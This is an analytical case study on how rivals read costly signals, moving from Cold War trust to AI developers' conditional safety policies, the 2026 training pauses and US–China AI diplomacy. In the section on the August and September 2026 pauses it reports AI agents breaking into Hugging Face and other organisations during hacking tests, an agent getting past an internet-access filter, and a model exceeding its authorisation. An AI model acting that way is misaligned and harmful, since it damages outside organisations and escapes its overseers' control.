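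Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a growth of trust. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, goes further and argues that the missile treaty would never have happened if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. This is hard to establish because Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to want the treaty.

The two accounts mostly explain different things. Decline helps explain why Gorbachev made concessions. It cannot by itself explain why Reagan took them as evidence of new aims while Weinberger and the agencies did not, because all of them knew that the Soviet economy was weak. Reagan's change of mind in 1988 also did not come from a belief that the Soviet threat had become physically smaller. His own defence establishment was still reporting that Soviet military power was growing.

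Economic decline makes some of the concessions weaker evidence of Soviet intentions. An aggressive but exhausted Soviet Union might have stopped testing, left Afghanistan and signed an arms treaty to recover its strength and resume the contest later, as intelligence analysts supposed. It would have had much less reason to introduce contested elections, and still less to give up Eastern Europe, which it would have needed when the contest resumed. In 1989 Moscow had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany alone. Despite its economic troubles, it could have used them against unarmed crowds, as it had used tanks against armed rebels in Hungary in 1956. It chose not to, and in 1990 it accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Economic pressure may have influenced that choice, but Soviet leaders in earlier crises had made large sacrifices to keep the region.

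Reagan and Shultz were right that Soviet aims towards the West had changed, and they reached that view before the most convincing evidence arrived. Reagan's confidence in Gorbachev's personal honesty was less well founded, since Gorbachev knew about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and denied it existed.

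## AI developers' safety policies and how rivals read their revision, 2018–2026

AI developers have published some of their assessments of rivals, unlike the American intelligence agencies, which recorded theirs of Gorbachev in secret estimates. They have done so because the safety policies of the largest companies contain clauses that apply only if a rival behaves in a certain way. To use such a clause, a company must first judge what its rivals have built and how well they guard it. This case covers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021.

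### Clauses that depend on a rival

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter for its work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

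Keeping this promise would require OpenAI to stop competing when the prize was largest. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, so the promise would not bind it if it had a low opinion of its rivals' values. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), did not repeat the promise. He wrote instead that he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

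Anthropic at first refused to let its rivals' conduct affect its own standards. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) set required safeguards for each of a series of AI Safety Levels, which were modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models justified its own. It would consider loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state.

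By version 2.2, in May 2025, the exception was much wider. Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed better security than the company had in place. But it might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

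Google DeepMind had adopted a similar condition that February. In version 2 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers use them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence that it is doing so. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the statement "we may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and named Max Tegmark, president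 of the Future of Life Institute, among the critics. The conditions appear immediately after that statement in the summary.

Another passage of the framework drew less attention and has fewer conditions. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival raises that baseline, which makes the risk that OpenAI would add look smaller. OpenAI did not commit to announcing this judgement, as it did with adjustments.

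Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic moved its promises to delay into an appendix on competitors and limited them to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. It does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind.

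### How doubt about a rival loosens safeguards

Companies keep much of their work secret, so a developer will often be unsure whether one of these conditions is met. The clauses differ in what they require of a developer that is unsure.

| Clause | What the developer has to believe | What follows if it believes this | What follows if it is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | It stops competing and helps the rival | It keeps competing |
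| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival has passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or soon will | It may lower its safeguards | It keeps its safeguards and its promise to pause |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's | It keeps its safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No rival is close, or every rival that is close has strong safeguards | It delays its own model as needed | It has no duty to delay |

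In 2025 Anthropic's promise to pause still applied if a rival was secretive, but since February 2026 its promise to delay has not applied in that case. In the appendix, the company acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. Some of its safeguards don't depend on rivals, including those that stop its models from helping people make biological and chemical weapons.

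A calculation shows how pessimism can spread from one developer to another. Suppose developers A and B would each like both of them to keep strong safeguards. Compared with loosening its safeguards, each gains 2 by keeping them if the other does too, and loses 3 if the other does not. If *q* is the probability that the other will keep them, keeping strong safeguards is worthwhile only if 2*q* is greater than 3(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* is above 0.6.

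A puts *q* at 0.55 and weakens its written pledge. B had put *q* at 0.70 and planned to keep its own pledge. But B thinks a developer that intends to keep strong safeguards would weaken its pledge with probability 0.3, and any other developer with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is one third, so B's estimate falls to about 0.44, and B weakens its pledge too. A then concludes that it was right to doubt B.

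Developer A was wrong about developer B at first, but A's response made B behave as A had feared. Someone who examined the two developers afterwards might conclude that A had judged B well. Soviet disbelief in Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not lead the United States to resume making them.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would help prevent such a spiral. If two developers with equal safeguards both followed this rule, neither could cite the other as a reason to lower its safeguards. A careless third company could still lead both to lower theirs to just above its own level. The rule also assumes that a company can compare its safeguards with a rival's, which is difficult from public information. OpenAI's requirement to confirm that a rival has developed or released a system is easier to apply, and it prevents the company from lowering its safeguards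 because of a forecast.

### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3.0. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported to find out more also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

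Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond as models crossed the thresholds, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, it doubted that one company could provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

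Anthropic's revised policy adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed its commitments partly because of a forecast about its rivals, without accusing any of them of having behaved this way.

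Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended the revision in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he said the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The 2025 footnote clearly supports him, but the 2023 policy does so less well, since the emergency it described was much narrower than ordinary competition between companies.

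In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy in conversation the way the footnote did. At most, they had said that the company would revise it as it learned what an effective policy looked like. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it helps explain why some people saw a broken promise. People who relied on what employees said, rather than on the footnote, would not have expected the commitment to change if rivals did not follow.

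In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, then decides for itself what a good argument is. Outsiders do have some means of checking, because the company promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, to have experts without major conflicts of interest review it. Those reviewers can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

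Other critics blamed competition. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presented the revision as part of an industry-wide loosening of safeguards in the race to be first. Tegmark told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling meaningful regulation. In his view, they all gave in to the incentives, and Anthropic was only the most striking example because it had talked most about safety. Anthropic also cites competition in explaining the revision, so the two sides disagree mainly about who was responsible for it. Both have some evidence on regulation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, voluntary policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic describes these laws as requiring companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which is much less than a duty to pause.

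Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department that winter is some evidence against the claim that the company simply gave in. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. A company that abandoned its principles whenever they hurt its business would probably have agreed to the department's terms. Hours after the department's response, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but the deal shows why a company might expect a rival to take its place if it held back alone.

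The timing of the revision also made some suspicion reasonable. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had judged that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but reported that such a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. A sceptic could conclude that the company dropped its pledge just as it was about to constrain it. However, Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. A company might have acted at this point either because the rule was unworkable or because it was inconvenient, so the timing is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was sincere. A strict rule also gives a company a reason to decide that its models have not crossed the threshold, which is a real argument for changing the rule.

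Anthropic has amended the policy several times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, still has the appendix on competitors.

### The delayed release of Claude

Before any of these revisions, CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) used Anthropic as an example of costly signalling in a case study of language model releases. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, several months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET treated the delay as a signal of restraint, because Anthropic had given up an early place in the market to avoid encouraging a race. OpenAI had published careful safety documentation for GPT-4, but CSET thought the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it and pushed rivals to hurry.

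Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was a member of OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) that Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues in an email that the brief was dangerous to the company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the brief as academic analysis. Senior figures at OpenAI discussed whether to remove her. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

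Altman reportedly complained about the damage to OpenAI, which leaves unclear whether he thought Anthropic's restraint was sincere. The episode suggests that people inside these companies may face consequences for speaking favourably of a rival in public, which is one reason to be careful about treating their silence as evidence of a low opinion.

CSET's interpretation of the delay is plausible but not certain. No accident or investigation is known to have forced Anthropic to wait, which makes the delay stronger evidence of its intentions. But a young company might have needed time to prepare a product, and a reputation for caution could help it recruit researchers. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it had put safety research ahead of public release and had begun to release Claude once the gap with other publicly available models had narrowed. Similarly, in Version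 3.0 Anthropic promises to wait while it has a significant lead but may go ahead once that lead is gone.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

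Both companies then stopped some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

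On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

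These pauses gave competitors a chance to gain ground. But a rival also has to consider whether a developer that cared little about safety would have done the same. A company whose agents attack outsiders has selfish reasons to stop them, including the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems. OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry by early September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

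Suppose that after such an attack a careful developer would pause with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.70. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so a rival that had thought the two equally likely would raise its estimate that the developer was careful from 0.50 to only 0.58 after seeing a pause. If nothing had gone wrong, the probabilities of a pause might be 0.30 for a careful developer and 0.02 for a careless one. The ratio would then be 15, and the estimate would rise to 0.94. These figures are invented to illustrate how much less a pause can reveal about a developer's motives when it follows an incident.

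OpenAI's 2025 framework also required it to halt development of any model with "Critical" hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, had reached that level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It began releasing a more limited version two days later. A rival could take the August pause as evidence that OpenAI will obey its own rule even when that delays its work, though the delay was short.

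Anthropic paused training in August even though its appendix on competitors did not require it to, which is evidence against the idea that the company gave up its pledge because it would never be willing to stop. But it paused only part of its training, and only after its models had broken into other organisations. The pause does not establish what Anthropic would do if a model became dangerous without having caused an incident and a competitor was about to overtake the company, a situation covered by the old pledge but not the new one.

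How rivals should read OpenAI's September pause depends partly on what caused it. A careless company would be unlikely to stop so much valuable work because an agent had queried a chatbot. But the Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Even a careless company might pause after that, to avoid government action. The pause would therefore be considerably stronger evidence of care under the first explanation than under the second, though both may be partly true. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers would not want an agent that exceeded its instructions.

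The pauses may have improved competitors' opinion of OpenAI's intentions, while the escapes lowered their opinion of its ability to control its models. The conditional clauses depend mostly on whether a rival's safeguards work, so competitors could believe that OpenAI was trying hard to be safe and still decide that it did not meet the standard that would oblige them to hold back.

### What the rivals themselves believed

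There is little direct evidence of how the companies read one another. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that two kinds of safety report in its framework paralleled reports in Anthropic's policy, so its staff had read the policy and thought parts of it worth adopting. In 2026 Anthropic credited OpenAI and Google DeepMind with introducing broadly similar policies soon after its own. That same month, Anthropic was preparing for a future in which some developers had weak protections, but it did not name any.

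Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have said publicly how it read version 3.0, or to have cited it as a reason to change its own policy. The comments by Tegmark, Mowshowitz and others are evidence of what observers thought, and the companies may have judged one another quite differently. The companies also do not seem to have published their private assessments of the 2026 pauses. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to pace its progress, Altman agreed in public, but he gave up little by doing so.

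OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so if it had used the 2025 clause to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's careless release, it should have said so. No such announcement was publicly known by early October 2026, which suggests that OpenAI had not used the clause, although it could still have given weight to rivals' models when assessing baseline risk. OpenAI has described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to revise its rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

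## American readings of China's statements on AI safety, 2023–2026

American AI developers have to judge rivals that include Chinese companies, whose government says that AI must stay under human control. Chinese officials have shown interest in international rules for AI since at least 2017, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly warned that people could lose control of the technology. Some Americans take such warnings as a sincere opening for cooperation. Others think China mainly wants diplomatic influence, or wants the United States to slow down while Chinese companies catch up.

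### Statements and acts

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of the statements. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The table separates the main statements from China's actions.

| Date | What China said or did | Kind |
|---|---|---|
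| October 2023 | The foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, supporting UN talks on an international institution to govern AI | Statement |
| November 2023 | China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which favours international cooperation on AI risks | Statement |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments | Company pledge |
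| 2025 | China gained its own AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Institution |
| July 2025 | The foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, calling for a widely recognised safety framework | Statement |
| July 2026 | Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control | Statement |
| September 2026 | China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents | Agreement |

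A government that did not mean the statements could have made them without giving up much. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai deserves slightly more weight than the others because Chinese officials take their lead from him. The premier, Li Qiang, had made the call for a global framework at the same conference a year earlier. Xi asked for measures to "forestall loss of control", which is a more specific worry than misuse or unfair access.

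The Chinese companies' commitments contain more detail. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compared them with the promises 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The two sets of commitments share some identical wording, and in both, companies promised to attack their own models to look for severe threats, to be open about what the models could do, and to create internal bodies responsible for safety.

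But the Chinese companies left out the main promise made in Seoul, which was to define levels of risk that a model must not cross and to say what they would do if one did. A developer that promises only to test its models remains free to release them whatever the results. Singer suggests that Beijing may have thought such limits too restrictive when it wanted AI to strengthen the economy.

Singer finds the 2024 commitments especially important because so few Chinese companies had joined the Seoul commitments. He thinks the government's implicit backing gives them further weight. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work. In 2019 and 2020, working groups from that alliance produced recommendations and a voluntary pledge that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The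 new commitments may therefore be an early draft of regulation. The earlier rules also show that the Chinese government is able and willing to constrain its technology companies, though they may reflect a desire to control what citizens see rather than a fear that AI will escape human control.

### A sincere opening, diplomacy or a way to catch up

MIRI takes the statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Five of the twelve entries in its memo concern CnAISDA or individual scholars rather than the government. One of these scholars, Yi Zeng, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Another, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead CnAISDA. Their fears do not establish what Xi believes, but a government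 that wanted only to sound concerned had little reason to let people with these views lead its safety institute.

The memo's method is weaker than some of its evidence. It collects only encouraging statements, and anyone who does that with a large government will find a dozen, whether or not the government is sincere. KGB officers found signs of war in the same way, by looking only for them. The statements are also not independent of one another, since Chinese ambassadors and ministers repeat an agreed position.

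Singer makes the narrower and more testable claim that Beijing often prepares to join an international arrangement by first launching a domestic version in its own political language. For example, it published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. If he is right, Americans who see a separate Chinese scheme as a rejection of the international one may be misreading it.

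A second interpretation is that China sincerely wants to talk, but mostly for the sake of its relations with Washington. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese side seemed to treat those talks as a "cooperation pillar" that helped stabilise the relationship, as climate talks once had. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in managing risk.

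Some of China's conduct in 2026 fits this view. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* (2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington in September, he linked AI governance to the two countries' wider need to manage their rivalry. Asia Times (2026) reports that China had also formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at the conference where Xi gave his July speech. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that the new talks would tend to focus on export controls, because both governments were coordinating them through their trade negotiators. A Chinese government that wanted easier access to American chips would have reason to keep an AI dialogue going even if it did not fear the technology.

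The most suspicious interpretation is that safety talk helps China catch up. A country that is behind gains from a shared slowdown whether or not it fears AI, so China might call for global rules out of either fear or ambition. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. However, China's commerce ministry claims that some Chinese models already lead the world. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have less to gain from a shared slowdown.

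American officials came close to this interpretation without stating it. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese leadership in AI the greatest danger to the United States (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Both remarks concern what China would do with a lead, so someone could agree with them and still think that Xi is afraid of losing control of AI.

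Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They attributed the American offer to talk to weakness, as Dulles had done with Soviet concessions.

### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In early 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. The dispute grew after 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3 and claimed world-class results for it. American officials threatened an investigation and sanctions.

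China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation lacked any evidence. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited some American companies' view that the technique is widely used. In the introduction to its translation of the reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, CSET points out that the ministry was both denying the practice and defending it as normal. The ministry also cited how soon Chinese models appear after American ones as evidence of China's own ability, but a company that copied quickly would also release its models soon after its rivals.

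In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. They named six Chinese companies, listed the American models each had allegedly targeted, and described distillation as the core of how these companies build their models. They alleged that teams had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them, and disputed the low training cost that had made DeepSeek famous. The next day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the charges unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

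The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Mao did not address any of the specific allegations. This is weak evidence that they are true, since foreign ministries often answer detailed charges with general denials. The Next Web also notes that distillation is not clearly illegal, and that American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work without a licence. The agencies answered that the Chinese companies had bypassed access controls, which is different from copying public web pages.

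If the charges are true, they show that some Chinese companies break a rival's rules to compete, which is relevant to whether those companies would keep a voluntary safety pledge. They would reveal much less about whether the Chinese government fears losing control of AI. A government could have that fear and still tolerate copying, because copying helps its industry and doesn't obviously make an accident more likely.

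The accusation should affect an observer's reading of the safety statements more if the observer thinks the two matters are closely connected. In an invented example, two observers each give a probability of 0.40 that the statements are sincere. The first thinks widespread distillation would happen with probability 0.6 under a sincere government and 0.8 under an insincere one, so learning of it lowers the probability of sincerity to 0.33. The second sees honesty as a single trait and puts those probabilities at 0.1 and 0.8, so the same news lowers the probability of sincerity to about 0.08. A commercial dispute could therefore nearly settle the safety question for someone who thinks a rival is honest either in everything or in nothing. In the 1980s, Washington's weak case about yellow rain may have damaged its better case about Sverdlovsk in this way.

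The two governments prepared for talks despite the accusations. In the same reply, the commerce ministry asked Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI.

### The dialogue and the chip rule

Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would discuss AI, as Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 4 September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side. The talks were to be the first official ones between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

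The two leaders met in Washington later that month. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump refused to slow American development. He complained that others wanted to stop American progress but did not make clear whether he meant China.

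The announcements left most of the practical questions open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American government's international broadcaster VOA that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computer systems without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

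Similar arrangements have had mixed results. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that talks between the two countries on shared risks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support alone produces "a channel rather than a process". Someone also has to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

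On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. But he added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

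Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in other countries. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips had been renting them in overseas data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Under the new rule, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence to import the chips. Suppliers also need permission to sell to data centres that rent Chinese firms more computing power than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide, according to VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

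The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and said it departed from what the leaders had agreed. The meeting was still friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two hugged briefly and that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

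By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working. The leaders' next chance to discuss it was the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump said in a television interview that Xi would attend, as Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported. On 4 December he was less definite, saying that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* (2026).

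### Whether the reading changed

Bessent's view of China seems to have changed little between June and November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November, just after the friendly meeting in Shenzhen, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using was for American developers to keep their lead. He had become more willing to discuss shared risks, but he could do that without thinking better of Beijing. Someone who thinks a rival is hostile still has reason to want a telephone line to it, because an accident could harm both countries or look like an attack.

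The chip rule is equally poor evidence that the American reading became harsher. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had failed to stop chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation that China's foreign ministry called groundless. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to that scandal. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meeting Chinese leaders.

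Bessent could support both the chip rule and the dialogue without changing his mind, because an official who believes that China and AI accidents are both dangerous would want both policies. According to the Commerce Department, his Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, so he was involved in preparing the restrictions while he was leading the dialogue.

The administration was also divided. Bessent said that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Trump was asked about the dispute and said that one side wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blowup", and both views were acceptable.

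Even if American officials had firmly believed that China was sincere, they might not have changed their policy much. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Reagan's government had refused to join Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium partly because it wanted to keep testing. Trump's government similarly wanted to keep its lead in AI, so its refusal to accept limits is weak evidence that it thought Xi was bluffing.

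### Acts that would be hard to fake

Most of what China did between 2023 and 2026 would also have made sense for an insincere government. Such a government could have signed declarations and sponsored a safety institute to gain influence abroad, and let companies promise tests because the tests would not oblige them to withhold anything. An agreement to report incidents also requires little until an incident happens.

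Using the channel would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a Chinese AI agent broke into foreign computers and Beijing told Washington before anyone else found out. The disclosure would embarrass a Chinese company, give American officials an argument for more restrictions and reveal something about what Chinese models can do, so a government that cared only about its image would probably keep quiet. Reporting an incident that the victims had already made public would show much less, since Beijing would have little left to hide.

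Triolo's first condition offers an earlier test. If China required its developers to report serious incidents to the state, and punished those that did not, it would be accepting a burden before any foreign government could see the benefit. Such a rule might also serve domestic surveillance, so it would matter what developers had to report. The fear that Xi described in July would explain a duty to report a model's attempts to evade control, but not a duty to report politically sensitive output.

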